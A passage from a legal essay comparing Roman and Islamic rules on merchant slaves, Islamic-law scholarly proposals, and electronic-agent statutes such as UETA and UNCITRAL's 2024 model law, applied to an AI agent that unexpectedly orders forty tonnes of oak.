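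Roman and Hanafi lawyers had two ways to protect an owner from a trader's mistakes. One was to limit the money, as with the peculium and with Hanafi permission, which according to Algar had to be unrestricted in scope. The other was to limit the tasks, as with the Roman shop manager, whose owner paid in full for anything within the job and nothing for anything outside it. An agent that restocks a workshop is most like the shop manager. The furniture maker appointed it to buy oak, so under the Roman rule the company would probably owe the full price.

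A limit on a manager's tasks protected the owner only if customers had proper notice of it. *Contracts*, a chapter of a book on the law of robots (Pagallo, 2013), quotes the Roman rules on how an owner could warn customers not to deal with a shop's manager. The notice had to hang in front of the shop, in letters readable from the ground, and in Greek or Latin depending on the place. If rain washed it away, the owner was liable as if there had been no notice. The owner was also liable if the manager took it down to cheat a customer, unless the customer was in on the fraud. By this standard, a spending limit in an AI agent's settings would not protect the furniture maker, because the timber yard could not see it.

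### A digital peculium

Pagallo proposes to revive the fund for robots. The owner of a trading robot would set aside a portfolio for it, perhaps with compulsory insurance on top, and would be liable only up to that amount. People who dealt with the robot could count on the portfolio to meet its obligations. His example is a robotic assistant that plans a professor's lecture tour and books the flights and hotels itself. He wants to protect owners from being ruined by their robots' decisions, and he worries that strict liability will discourage people from using robots.

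SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, an article for technology lawyers, had already singled out the peculium as the most important Roman mechanism to consider for software agents. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, likes the fund partly because it avoids making robots into legal persons, which he considers premature. A stronger version of Pagallo's proposal comes much closer to giving the robot a company-like status, because the robot alone would be liable, out of its own peculium, and its users and operators would not be responsible for its malfunctions.

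The weaker version is workable for contracts. A timber yard that can check the size of the fund can refuse an order for forty tonnes of oak, or ask for payment in advance. That puts the yard in the same position as the date suppliers, or arguably a better one, since it could look up the balance in a second. If it can't check the fund, the limit moves the loss from the company that chose to use the agent to a supplier that didn't.

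Pagallo also wants to use the peculium for driverless cars, but the case is weaker there because a pedestrian cannot inspect a car's fund before crossing the road. Somebody other than the owner would have to set the fund's minimum size, and Pagallo expects data from test programmes to show how large the fund and the insurance should be. But once the law requires enough insurance to cover the likely victims, the insurance provides most of the protection and the peculium hardly any.

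Heine and Quintavalla complain that writers on AI have looked too much at the peculium and too little at the other five actions. The Romans kept several remedies side by side for different kinds of business, and Heine and Quintavalla recommend the same for AI. Most historians, they report, think the unlimited actions came before the limited ones. Luuk de Ligt argues the reverse, because he thinks praetors were unlikely to jump straight from no liability to unlimited liability. The evidence does not settle the dispute, but the two orders suggest different policies for a new technology. Lawmakers can start with unlimited liability to protect suppliers and relax the rules later, or start with limited liability to shelter owners who experiment and tighten the rules once the business is established.

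### What Akyüz and Hacak conclude about AI

Akyüz and Hacak do not think an AI system can have a dhimma in Islamic law, because it lacks the human qualities that a dhimma requires. They therefore find the rules on slavery more suitable than those for free persons, and suggest comparing an AI system's legal status to that of the merchant slave, and liability for a robot's wrongs to liability for a slave's wrongs. They warn that the comparison is limited because an enslaved person had a will and could use it.

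They find the comparison attractive because an enslaved person did not count as a person in law, and so lacked full capacity to bear duties, yet could still be a party to contracts. An AI agent seems to be in the same position. But this is hard to reconcile with their own account of Hanafi law. The trader had a dhimma, though a reduced one, and could take on unlimited debt in it. He also had reason. Permission worked because it removed an obstacle for a human being who could already understand a bargain and owe the price. When a furniture maker gives an AI agent permission to buy wood, the agent may have some understanding (people disagree about that), but it has no dhimma. The Shafi'i view has the same difficulty, because there too the unpaid debt remains in the trader's dhimma.

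The order of payment doesn't suit AI agents well either. An AI agent can have trading capital if someone provides it. A copy of a software agent usually has little or no sale value, because buyers can get one from the developer. A claim for the remainder would be as worthless as any other postponed claim against software. If these rules had applied to the dates and the trader had been software, the suppliers would have recovered nothing after the cash payment.

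The human trader also had his own reasons to be careful. Akyüz and Hacak mention better working conditions, higher social standing and more freedom of movement, and a trader who ran up debts risked a forced sale. Heine and Quintavalla point out that Roman praetors could design remedies with the slave's likely reaction in mind, whereas such incentives can work on the makers of an AI system but not on the system itself. A developer can train a system to avoid losses, but the incentive to do so is the developer's. Heine and Quintavalla also note that a Roman owner answered for a slave's wrong only if the slave had been at fault, and that it is hard to say what fault would mean for software.

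### The objection to using slavery as a model

Many people will object to the analogy on moral grounds, even if the accounting works. The law that produced these rules let owners sell people, rent them out and leave them to their heirs. Encyclopaedia Iranica records that an owner could make two of his slaves marry each other, and had an unrestricted right to sex with the unmarried women he owned. In theory enslaved people were captives of war, but the wars were often raids by professional slavers, and Algar finds that the jurists never condemned these raids. In the example, the court sells a human being for 4,000 dirhams because theft and spoilage ruined a shipment of dates.

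Akyüz and Hacak open their study by describing slavery as the reduction of a human being from a subject of law to an object. They argue that the rules are still worth studying for their legal reasoning now that the institution has gone, which is a reasonable defence of historical work. Pagallo leaves the ethics of his comparison to a later chapter, and nobody in this literature recommends slavery.

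The objection concerns accuracy as well as respect. Akyüz and Hacak report that some people compare robots to slaves because slaveholding societies regarded enslaved people as "speaking tools". This was the owners' description, and it was false. Even Roman lawyers did not hold to it consistently. *Serviles personae in Roman Law* (Pelloso 2018) describes a law of sale and agency that treated slaves sometimes as mere objects and sometimes as real individuals. Hanafi jurists allowed the merchant slave to trade precisely because he was a speaking, reasoning person, so a comparison that starts by treating him as a tool leaves out the reason he could trade.

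Rules modelled on slavery would also be a terrible starting point if some future AI system turned out to have interests of its own. Heine and Quintavalla doubt that anyone will ever be able to settle whether an AI system is fundamentally different from a human being.

The separate fund is the part of the model that remains usable, with creditors paid before the owner and a limit that outsiders can see. Lawmakers can adopt it without mentioning slavery. A company's creditors already divide its assets in much the same way, without a court having to sell a person to pay them.

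## Proposals by scholars of Islamic law: restricted agent or artificial person

Scholars of Islamic law who write about AI mostly agree that software lacks reason in the sense the classical jurists meant, and so cannot be an ordinary party to a contract. Some treat an AI agent as an instrument with limited authority and hold its user responsible for what it does. Others would make it an artificial person, as Islamic law arguably did with charitable endowments. Their critics see no need for a new status and would keep treating it as property.

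### Restricted agency

Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, work out the first answer in detail for smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically once certain conditions are met. In their view, AI lacks the reason (*aql*) that full capacity to act requires, because it has no consciousness, moral understanding or awareness of consequences. They place it under *wakala muqayyada*, or restricted agency, in which a principal authorises an agent to do only specified things. The code and settings define the limits, and whatever the AI does within them binds the principal.

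A human agent needs reason too. Saparwadi and colleagues concede that AI fails this condition, but reply that the condition exists to make sure the agent can carry out the task, which AI often does better than a person. Hussein and Fayyad (2023), in *Towards Granting of Legal Personality to Autonomous Robots in the UAE*, reject agency for robots. They hold that agency requires two persons with legal capacity, and that jurists agree an insane person cannot be an agent. On that view, software cannot be an agent however well it does the task.

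To fill the gap, Saparwadi and colleagues propose "functional discernment". They say a well-programmed AI system can tell beneficial acts from harmful ones, as a discerning child can, because it processes data, checks that the agreed conditions hold, and rejects input that doesn't fit the contract. They liken this rejection to turning down a bad deal. They don't claim that this amounts to reason, and they use it only to validate the software's part in a larger contract between humans. The standard is low, since a vending machine that returns a foreign coin also rejects input that doesn't fit the contract.

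The consent therefore has to come from the humans, who give it when they agree to use the smart contract. This is easiest to defend in the Hanafi school, which treats offer and acceptance as the only essential element of a contract, so code that both sides have approved can serve as the offer and acceptance. Most other jurists count the parties themselves as essential too, and software doesn't qualify as a party. The article gives the example of Fizzy, an AXA flight insurance that pays automatically when a flight is late by a set time, such as two hours. The passenger and the insurer settle every term before the plane leaves, whereas the furniture maker and the timber yard had made no earlier agreement for the agent to carry out.

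### When the agent exceeds its limits

Saparwadi and colleagues base liability mainly on a maxim, *al-kharaj bi al-daman*, under which whoever benefits from a thing also bears its risk. The developer who sells the software, the platform owner who leases it and the business that uses it all benefit, so the maxim alone doesn't determine which of them is liable. Saparwadi and colleagues put the main burden on whoever has the most control, which for the oak order is probably the furniture maker.

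They then allow that the principal may escape liability if the AI acts outside its limits because someone has hacked it or because it behaves in an unforeseen way that goes against its programming. If a human agent had overstepped, the timber yard could at least try to claim from the agent. Here it would have nobody to claim from, since the software has no dhimma. The exception also covers the unforeseen behaviour that makes people worry about AI agents.

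Later in the same article they take the opposite position, attributing every harmful act of an AI system to its programmer or user, including acts that nobody could predict. They deny that any "AI error" can reduce human liability, and they hold the user liable even for bugs. Their conclusion likewise puts all liability on the person or company behind the AI. Limiting the exception to hacking, where another human is to blame, would not reconcile the two passages, because the exception expressly includes unforeseen behaviour. The strict version is probably the article's position, since the article ends with it. It is also the more sensible rule, because the furniture maker is better placed than the timber yard to find out what its agent might do.

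But under the strict version, restricting the agency has very little effect. The reason to restrict an agent's authority is that acts outside it don't bind the principal. If the furniture maker answers for those acts too, its position is the same as if it had used a tool. The limits would also often be hard to identify. Saparwadi and colleagues think of them as written into the code and open to audit, which suits a simple program. But if a furniture maker told its agent only to keep the workshop stocked, nobody could tell from that instruction whether forty tonnes was too much.

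### The merchant slave as a precedent

Saparwadi and colleagues support their proposal by comparing an AI agent to a merchant slave, which they call the most precise analogy available. They say the slave could make binding sales but had no dhimma, so all his debts fell on his master, just as an AI agent's would fall on its user.

Hanafi law, by contrast, put the debts in the trader's own dhimma and limited the owner's loss. Under the rule Saparwadi and colleagues describe, the owner in the case of the spoiled dates would have been 16,000 dirhams worse off. They also contradict themselves, because they later say that a slave who exceeded his permission became personally liable once he was free, and he would have needed a dhimma to bear that debt until then.

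The mistake affects the result, because a furniture maker treated like the Hanafi owner would have limited liability, whereas Saparwadi and colleagues want it to be fully liable. The classical rule supports Pagallo's digital peculium better than it supports making the user pay everything.

They are also inconsistent about how strong the analogy is. In *qiyas*, the jurists' method of analogy, a scholar extends a ruling from a known case to a new one because both share the cause behind the ruling. The cause may be equally strong in both, as when a jurist treats burning an orphan's property like wrongly consuming it. It may be weaker in the new case, as in the article's example of beer, which they describe as less intoxicating than wine. It may also be stronger in the new case. The Qur'an forbids saying a contemptuous "uff" to one's parents, so hitting them must be forbidden too.

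Saparwadi and colleagues first call the analogy between the slave and AI equal, but later call it weaker because the slave had reason and AI has none. They still use the weaker analogy to derive a liability stricter than the master's, arguing that if a master answers for a slave who can reason, a user must all the more answer for a machine that can't. Islamic jurists use the same form of argument to infer a ban on hitting one's parents from the Quran's ban on saying "uff" to them.

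The analogy's shared cause is a bigger problem than the label. By their own account, the slave's liability passed to his master because he lacked freedom, not reason, whereas AI lacks reason. They reply that both depend on an owner, but a goat does too, and under the Majalla its owner often pays nothing. The case for making the user pay is stronger if it rests only on the maxim about benefit and risk.

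### Several parties and a common fund

When the user is not at fault, Saparwadi and colleagues turn to *kafala* (guarantee) and *takaful*, the mutual guarantee on which Islamic insurance rests. Each party would guarantee its own part: the developer the code, the user the data it enters, the platform operator the infrastructure, and any outside data supplier the accuracy of its data. If the agent ordered too much oak because a stock-counting company had wrongly reported empty shelves, that company would pay. If nobody could trace the cause, the victim would draw on a common fund to which everyone involved had contributed in proportion to their risk and benefit.

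The word "guarantee" doesn't quite fit here, because the article defines a guarantor as someone who takes on another's obligation. A developer who answers for its own code is giving something more like a warranty. The common fund is the more useful idea, because the timber yard could collect from it even if nobody was to blame, and without anyone having to decide what the agent is. Saparwadi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not designed the fund's rules or its claims procedure. Those would involve most of the hard decisions, such as how much the furniture maker pays in before anything has gone wrong.

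### Artificial personality

Sitiris and Busari agree that AI lacks the traits for natural capacity, but conclude that it can have an artificial personality. They rely mainly on the maxim that everything is permissible unless a text expressly forbids it. The maxim removes an objection to artificial personality but gives no reason to grant it, and it would equally permit artificial personality for a forklift. They also don't say what the new person would own. For damage, they apply vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee, so the AI's owner or operator pays and the victim receives no more than if the AI had no personality.

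They also suggest placing AI under interdiction. Hanafi jurists allowed this for a few sane adults to protect the public: the mufti who corrupts people's religion, the ignorant doctor, and the bankrupt contractor who takes on services he can't deliver. This is a decent precedent for banning an AI system from, say, giving medical advice, but not for making the system a person, because interdiction takes away a capacity that the mufti and the doctor already had.

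Saparwadi and colleagues object to legal personality for AI because, they argue, a legal subject would have the right to worship, vote and go to school. This isn't a good objection, because a company is a legal person and has no right to go to school.

### The endowment and the treasury

Two old institutions support artificial personality better than the maxim does. In an endowment (*waqf*), someone dedicates property such as farmland to a purpose or a group of beneficiaries, and a supervisor manages it. Hussein and Fayyad explain that the supervisor can sell the harvest and buy machinery and animals, and that these belong to the endowment, not to the beneficiaries. A tenant who is late with the rent owes it to the endowment, not to the supervisor. The endowment therefore seems to be an owner and a creditor, and on this view it has its own finances from which to pay what it owes. Modern writers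 often say the same of the public treasury (*bayt al-mal*).

Scholars disagree about whether the classical jurists thought of institutions such as the treasury and the endowment as legal persons. Abideen and Ghani (2024), in *The Concept of Legal Personality*, collect the main positions. The orientalist Joseph Schacht denied that they did. He held that the treasury belonged to the Muslim community, meaning all individual Muslims added together, and that an endowment was property withdrawn from circulation, though jurists did not agree on who then owned it. The Pakistani jurist Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee thinks the jurists knew the idea of a fictitious person and deliberately rejected it. The Egyptian judge Abdul Qadir Awda held that Islamic law had recognised such persons from the beginning, and counted schools and hospitals among them. Mustafa al-Zarqa thought Islamic law had accepted the idea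 without using the name.

Sir Abdur Rahim, an Indian judge writing in 1911, noticed what looks like a gradual change. Early jurists wanted a trustee to receive any gift to a mosque, while later ones let people give to the mosque directly.

Hussein and Fayyad quote the jurist Ali al-Khafif, who held that jurists had devised the theory of legal capacity to keep their rulings consistent, so it can change as transactions change. He found nothing in the Qur'an or the Prophet's example against giving companies and institutions separate finances. If he is right, lawmakers can create new holders of duties regardless of what medieval jurists thought of the treasury.

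An AI agent still doesn't fit the precedent well. An endowment can own and owe but can't act, so a human supervisor has to sell the harvest, whereas an AI agent could sell the harvest but can't own it or owe anything. Like the infant who owes for broken glass, the endowment shows that a holder of duties needs no mind, but not that something without a mind can validly act. Awda made a similar distinction when he denied that treasuries and endowments could bear criminal responsibility, since they have no perception or choice.

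If followed closely, the precedent leads to a fund for the agent's debts, managed by a human supervisor. Even that fund might not need to be a legal person. Abideen and Ghani also describe a German school, led by the nineteenth-century jurist Alois Brinz, which held that corporate property belongs to a purpose rather than to any person. Schacht's view of the endowment is similar.

### The UAE proposal

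Hussein and Fayyad want more than a fund. They start from the UAE's 1985 Civil Transactions Law, in which Article 316 made anyone in control of a machine liable for the harm it did, except for harm nobody could have averted. They argue that an autonomous robot is not a thing in the law's sense, because the Federal Supreme Court had described things as inanimate objects that cannot move unless their owner intervenes, and they conclude that it belongs among persons. That doesn't follow, since animals also move without their owner's help, and the same law dealt with them in Article 314 without making them persons.

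They don't want to copy the company, though. A company acts through a human representative, whereas a robot decides for itself, and they fear that full legal capacity would put it beyond human control. They next consider the Islamic rules on slavery, under which a victim would claim first against the robot's money and then against its sale value. They find these too narrow because the robot could not make contracts, apparently with the ordinary slave in mind, since the merchant slave could. (Their survey of foreign law needs care as well. They describe the American law professor Ryan Calo as a German jurist.)

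They settle on the capacity of a discerning minor, which under the 1985 law meant someone aged seven to twenty-one. The robot would make contracts under a guardian's supervision. It could also have a bank deposit for people who deal with it to claim against, an idea they take from the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor.

The guardian is the weak point. If the guardian approves each order, the timber yard has the same problem as with a child's purchase. If the guardian approves everything in advance, nobody checks the individual orders, and the arrangement is much like the merchant slave's permission. Hussein and Fayyad seem to prefer the second version, because they describe a robot that runs its business independently of its owner, with profits and losses going into its own funds. For a sufficiently aware robot, they would limit liability to those funds unless the human responsible had deliberately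 contributed to the harm. This is close to the stronger version of Pagallo's digital peculium.

### What Sophia's citizenship changed

Several of these writers mention Sophia, a humanoid robot. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it would make Sophia a citizen. *The Concept of Al-'Ahliyyah and Takyif Fiqhiyy for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and Hamdan, 2024) presents this as recognition of a robot as a legal subject with certain capacities. Sitiris and Busari ask whether the citizenship gives Sophia the rights and responsibilities of a human, and leave the question open.

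Neither article identifies a decree, statute or court decision that let the robot own property, owe money or make a contract, so the announcement is weak evidence that the Saudi law of capacity changed. Citizenship is also a poor test of legal capacity, because a foreign visitor to Riyadh can buy goods and owe money for them without being a citizen.

### Keeping AI as property

Despite what they write about Sophia, Yunos and colleagues think the soundest view in Islamic law is that a robot has no capacity and is simply property. They cite al-Taftazani, a fourteenth-century scholar who imagined a non-human creature with reason. He held that it would still have no duties or rights because it would have no dhimma.

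This is a serious problem for anyone who bases legal capacity on intelligence. Hussein and Fayyad say that robots deserve legal capacity because they deal with their surroundings intelligently and independently. Saparwadi and colleagues would reconsider their analogy if AI ever developed a consciousness equivalent to human reason. Al-Taftazani would not have accepted either argument. Anyone replying to him would have to follow al-Khafif and treat the dhimma as something jurists can extend, as many jurists have done for companies.

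Yunos and colleagues would accept a limited status for robots, based on the rules for slaves and under human control, if other countries agreed to recognise electronic persons. They rule out giving robots the capacity of an adult human, on religious and moral grounds. They recall that some jurists of the last century rejected artificial persons, arguing that only humans have a dhimma, while others found support for them in the classical texts on the state, the endowment and the treasury. They expect the same disagreement over AI.

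Almazrouei, Samudin and colleagues (2026), in *The Legal Nature of Artificial Intelligence and Related Sharia Rulings*, see no need for a new status. AI has neither a will nor a dhimma, they argue, and the existing Islamic and UAE rules on damage are enough. Responsibility may fall on the developer, the operator or the custodian, according to how far each was at fault and caused the harm. They would add clearer standards for high-risk uses, a duty to keep records of automated decisions, and wider insurance. (They also report that most scholars forbid making full likenesses of living beings, so Sophia's face might be a problem before its citizenship was.)

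Even on their reading of the UAE code, Article 92 lets lawmakers recognise new groups of persons or of property as legal persons, and Article 93 requires every such person to have a representative who expresses its will. A single AI agent is not obviously a group of either kind, but a fund set aside for the agent's debts, with a human representative, might be, which is roughly the conclusion drawn from the endowment.

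These proposals are individual scholars' arguments, and none builds on a ruling about AI from the Islamic Fiqh Academy, which approved limited liability for companies. Saparwadi and colleagues support their scheme of guarantees with a fatwa from Indonesia's National Sharia Council, but it dates from 2000 and concerns guarantees in general.

If lawmakers follow Almazrouei and colleagues and leave AI as property, a neighbour whose stock a driverless forklift crushed would have a reasonable idea of whom to claim against. It would be less clear whether a timber yard could claim the price of oak that an AI agent ordered, because rules on damage don't settle whether an order that no human saw made a contract.

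## Electronic agent statutes: valid contracts made by software that has no capacity

Many countries passed electronic commerce statutes years ago that let an order form a contract even if no human saw it. These statutes don't give software legal capacity. The parties to the contract are the people or companies that use the software, and only their capacity matters. The furniture maker's agent therefore needs neither a dhimma nor the discernment of a seven-year-old for its oak order to form a contract.

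### The American act

An early and influential example is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text that almost every American state has since enacted. The drafters mainly wanted electronic records to count wherever the law had required paper, and otherwise to leave contract law as it was. They cited a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people who wrote cheques to keep the cancelled ones.

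Section 2 defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. The official comments give the examples of a bookseller's website that takes and confirms orders by itself, and a car maker's computer that orders parts from a supplier's computer when the information it receives falls within set limits. The act separately defines a "person" as an individual, a company, a trust, a government body or another legal or commercial entity. A transaction takes place between persons, so an electronic agent is involved in the transaction but can't be a party to it.

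The comments call the electronic agent a tool and hold its user responsible for the results because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters suspected that this description might not last. Quoting a 1996 article by Tom Allen and Robin Widdison, they said that a computer might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for itself, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. They didn't explain what a court should then do differently. They probably wanted the definition to keep covering such systems, since otherwise the most capable software would fall outside the act.

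Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a valid contract for their users even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent and a human can form one too. A contract requires intention, which the drafters say comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. On that view, the furniture maker formed its intention when it set up the agent, even though nobody there intended to buy forty tonnes of oak that night.

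This fits the car maker well, because it chose the part and the conditions for ordering it. It fits the oak order less well, because the furniture maker meant to keep its workshop stocked and never thought about forty tonnes. But contract law mostly judges intention by what the other side could reasonably see, and the timber yard saw an order from a customer.

The user's own capacity still matters, because the act doesn't change the rest of contract law. If a ten-year-old sets up a shopping agent and it buys trainers, the seller has dealt with a ten-year-old, and the ordinary rules on minors' contracts apply. A Hanafi jurist who accepted the same approach would say the purchase, however capable the software, is pending until the child's guardian ratifies it.

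### Attribution and mistakes under the American act

Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". The comments explain that a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents. In one example, much like the furniture maker's workshop, a company's computer is programmed to order goods in response to stock information. It sends out a purchase order with the company's name on it, and the order is the company's act. The drafters added that the rule prevents anyone from ascribing the order to the machine instead of "the person operating or programing" it. They seem to have assumed that the same company would operate and program the machine, which is no longer a safe assumption.

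The yard can use any kind of evidence to prove that the order is attributable to the furniture maker. A security procedure, such as a login or a digital key, may show that the order came from the furniture maker's system and may help to answer a claim that a hacker sent it.

Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages sent between the parties. Suppose a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes this to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching such errors, and the buyer followed it but the seller did not, the buyer can avoid the larger order. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can also undo it if the agent offered no chance to correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, deal with any goods as instructed and not have benefited from them. A confirmation screen is enough to remove this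 protection, so businesses have a good reason to provide one.

None of this helps the furniture maker much, because its agent chose forty tonnes and the message reached the yard intact. The comments leave errors of this kind to the general law of mistake. As they summarise it, a party that alone made a mistake can get out of the contract if it did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other side had reason to know of it. The yard might have had reason to wonder about forty tonnes if it had sold the company four every month, but not if it had never dealt with the company before. Even if the yard had reason to know, the furniture maker may bear the risk because it let software place orders without a limit.

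### The UN convention and the name "electronic agent"

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts treaties and model statutes for governments to adopt, prepared a similar rule for contracts between businesses in different countries. The rule became Article 12 of the UN *Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2005). According to UNCITRAL, the convention came into force on 1 March 2013. It does not cover purchases for personal or household use.

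Article 12 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed" each step. Because of the words "sole ground", a court can still refuse for any of the usual reasons, such as fraud or a human party's lack of capacity.

The 2005 convention uses the term "automated message system" instead of "electronic agent". UNCITRAL had already decided in the 1990s that such a system was not comparable to a sales agent, according to its secretariat's note on the convention. It thought that parts of agency law, including rules that limit liability when an agent misbehaves, could not apply to a computer, and that the person on whose behalf the computer was programmed should ultimately be responsible for any message it generated. The secretariat also warns against reading Article 12 as making a computer "the subject of rights and obligations". That rules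 out a capacity to bear duties. The system does not need a separate capacity to act either, because its messages count as coming from the company that uses it.

Article 14 lets people withdraw typing errors, much as the American act does, but the right belongs to the business the person was working for. Suppose a clerk at a foreign timber yard types a price of €40 a tonne instead of €400 into the furniture maker's purchasing system. The yard can withdraw the price if the system gave the clerk no chance to correct it, and if the yard gives notice as soon as possible and has received no material benefit. According to the note, this needed a special rule because in some countries a mistaken party can get out of a contract only by showing that the other side knew or should have known of the mistake, which is almost impossible when the other side is a machine.

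The furniture maker could face the same difficulty in reverse. If the yard's computer accepted the oak order automatically, nobody at the yard had a chance to notice anything odd. The convention has no rule for errors a system makes by itself. The note says that whoever uses the system should generally be responsible for them, but records an argument for relaxing this principle when nobody could reasonably have anticipated the message. UNCITRAL thought the question too complicated for a uniform rule at that stage and left it to the courts.

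### The 2024 model law

Almost two decades later, UNCITRAL returned to the question and adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) contains the text and a guide for legislators. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. It covers both systems that always produce the same output from the same input and systems that do not, so it includes AI agents. The drafters avoided calling the systems "autonomous" and their outputs "decisions" because they thought both words suggested an independent will.

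Article 5 repeats the rule that a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 covers attribution in more detail than the earlier texts. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an output is. If they have not, the output is attributed to the person who uses the system to produce it. The guide lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

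The guide also explains that the older approach needed updating because earlier texts assumed that the parties programmed or ran their own systems, or had someone do it for them, whereas businesses now often use systems that other companies operate. If the furniture maker rents its agent from a software company, the oak order is still almost certainly the furniture maker's act, because it put the agent to work and wanted the wood. The model law doesn't affect any claim the furniture maker has against the software company.

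Under Article 7, a court cannot refuse to attribute an output merely because it was unexpected. The drafters also considered a rule on how to determine what a user knew or intended when a system acted without review. Some suggested looking at the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. The drafters left the question to judges, and Singapore's courts have already faced it in a dispute over automated currency trades.

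### When the output is unexpected

Article 8, which countries can choose to include, is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule for the oak order. The yard would lose the right to rely on the order if the furniture maker could not reasonably have expected it and the yard knew, or should have known, that the furniture maker did not expect it. The furniture maker could then deny that there was a contract.

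The test of what the furniture maker could have expected is objective. Information about the system counts, although according to the guide a user may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive. A furniture maker whose software supplier had warned that the agent sometimes misreads stock levels would struggle to argue that a huge order was unforeseeable. The better known it becomes that AI agents do strange things, the harder it will be for any deployer to use Article 8. That seems fair, for the same reason that the Majalla makes an owner pay for damage his bull does after a neighbour has warned him about it.

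The yard's knowledge matters just as much. A regular supplier that received an order for ten times the usual amount in the middle of the night might well have to telephone before cutting the wood. A new supplier would have nothing to compare the order with and could hold the furniture maker to it, at least under Article 8. (The ordinary law of mistake would still apply.)

If the yard's sales are also automated, the question is what a reasonable person in the yard's position ought to have known. A court could plausibly ask whether a sensible yard would have set its system to flag very large orders. The guide doesn't cover this issue, which will probably matter more as buyers and sellers both come to use agents.

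Article 8 therefore protects an innocent yard, which the exception for unforeseen behaviour that Saparwadi and colleagues suggest would not.

Some participants in the drafting did not want the article, because they thought existing law could already handle unexpected outputs and a special provision might interfere with basic concepts of national contract law. The article also fits poorly with UNCITRAL's general policy of applying the same contract rules whether or not a machine was involved. These objections are reasonable in a country with a well-developed law of mistake, but the article would be more useful where courts have little existing law to apply.

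Businesses can also agree on different rules among themselves. UNCITRAL gives the example of algorithmic trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions. The European Law Institute, an association that drafts proposals for European law, is working on standard terms for business contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft from May 2026 that the institute has not yet approved. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. Using terms like those in the draft, the furniture maker and the yard could agree in advance that any order above ten tonnes needs a human signature.

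*Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, describes a new model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting.

### The United Arab Emirates and Indonesia

Two countries where Islamic law has shaped at least part of the legal system have similar statutes. The United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decree Law of 2021 on Electronic Transactions and Trust Services* replaced a 2006 law on 2 January 2022, according to Fawcett's *Sign of the Times*. Article 11 makes a contract between two automated systems valid and enforceable even if no human took a direct part in making it. Article 12 treats a document sent by such a system as coming from the person who programmed it to run automatically, or on whose behalf someone else programmed it.

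Neither article mentions the system's capacity. The statute's definitions do refer to checking the identity and capacity of a *person*, meaning a human being or a legal person such as a company. The classical grades of capacity remain in the UAE's civil law, where they apply to people. A court applying Article 11 has no reason to ask whether a purchasing program resembles an infant or a discerning child.

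In 2023, Hussein and Fayyad argued for giving robots the capacity of a discerning minor. UAE law already enforced contracts between automated systems without a guardian, which weakens part of their case. Their proposal would still add something if it gave the robot money of its own, which Articles 11 and 12 do not.

Article 11 refers to systems "prepared and programmed in advance for this purpose". This wording could cause trouble for AI agents because it describes an ordinary web shop better than a general-purpose agent that works out for itself how to restock a workshop. A furniture maker could argue that its agent was not programmed to buy from a particular timber yard, or in a particular quantity. A court would probably reject that argument, since the company did set the agent up to buy wood.

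The other detail is that when a human deals with an automated system, the article provides for a contract if that person knows, or should know, that the system will make the contract automatically. If the agent wrote to the yard's sales manager in natural prose and signed with the furniture maker's name, the manager may not have known it was software. It would be strange if the furniture maker could escape the contract because its agent passed for a person. The condition makes more sense as a protection for the human, who may not realise that a click or a reply is about to create a contract.

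Indonesia's *Law Number 11 of 2008 Concerning Electronic Information and Transactions* (2008) uses the American term "electronic agent" for an automated device that acts on electronic information and "is operated by Persons". The law's official explanation treats online activities as real legal acts despite their virtual form, and requires the actor to be "a Person who has committed an actual legal act". An electronic transaction is therefore a legal act that somebody commits by using a computer, and the program does not count as the actor.

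These provisions do not draw on *ahliyya* or the dhimma either, which is less surprising than in the UAE because Indonesia's general contract law descends from the Dutch civil code. Indonesia has amended the statute twice. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Indonesia amends Electronic Information and Transactions Law* (2024), the 2016 amendment introduced the concept of electronic system providers and a right to be forgotten, and the January 2024 amendment revised articles that had caused public controversy.

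Both countries could validate the contract without deciding whether Islamic law could recognise software as a person. Almazrouei and colleagues, who think AI has no dhimma and should remain property, could therefore accept both statutes.

### Harm to people outside the contract

The statutes are much less useful when the furniture maker's driverless forklift crushes a neighbour's stock, because the neighbour neither made nor accepted an offer. The American act applies only between parties that have agreed to deal electronically, and the neighbour made no such agreement.

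UNCITRAL's model law deliberately covers only the use of automated systems in making and performing contracts, and even there its guide separates attribution from liability. Attributing an act to a company is normally a step towards making it liable, but other law decides whether the company owes anything and how much. The guide suggests that countries may find the same concepts helpful when they deal with harm outside contracts, but this suggestion is addressed to legislators and doesn't give a neighbour harmed by an automated system a claim.

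The American comment that a tool's user is responsible for its results does not cover the forklift, because it explains a definition in a statute about transactions. The law also does not generally hold people liable for everything their tools do. If the head flies off a carpenter's hammer and breaks a window, the carpenter's liability will often depend on whether he was careless. The neighbour would likewise have to rely on the general law of damage, with its difficulties about fault and control.

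Even for contracts, the statutes do not set aside any money, so if the furniture maker is insolvent, the yard joins its other creditors.

### Why agency law does not fill the gap

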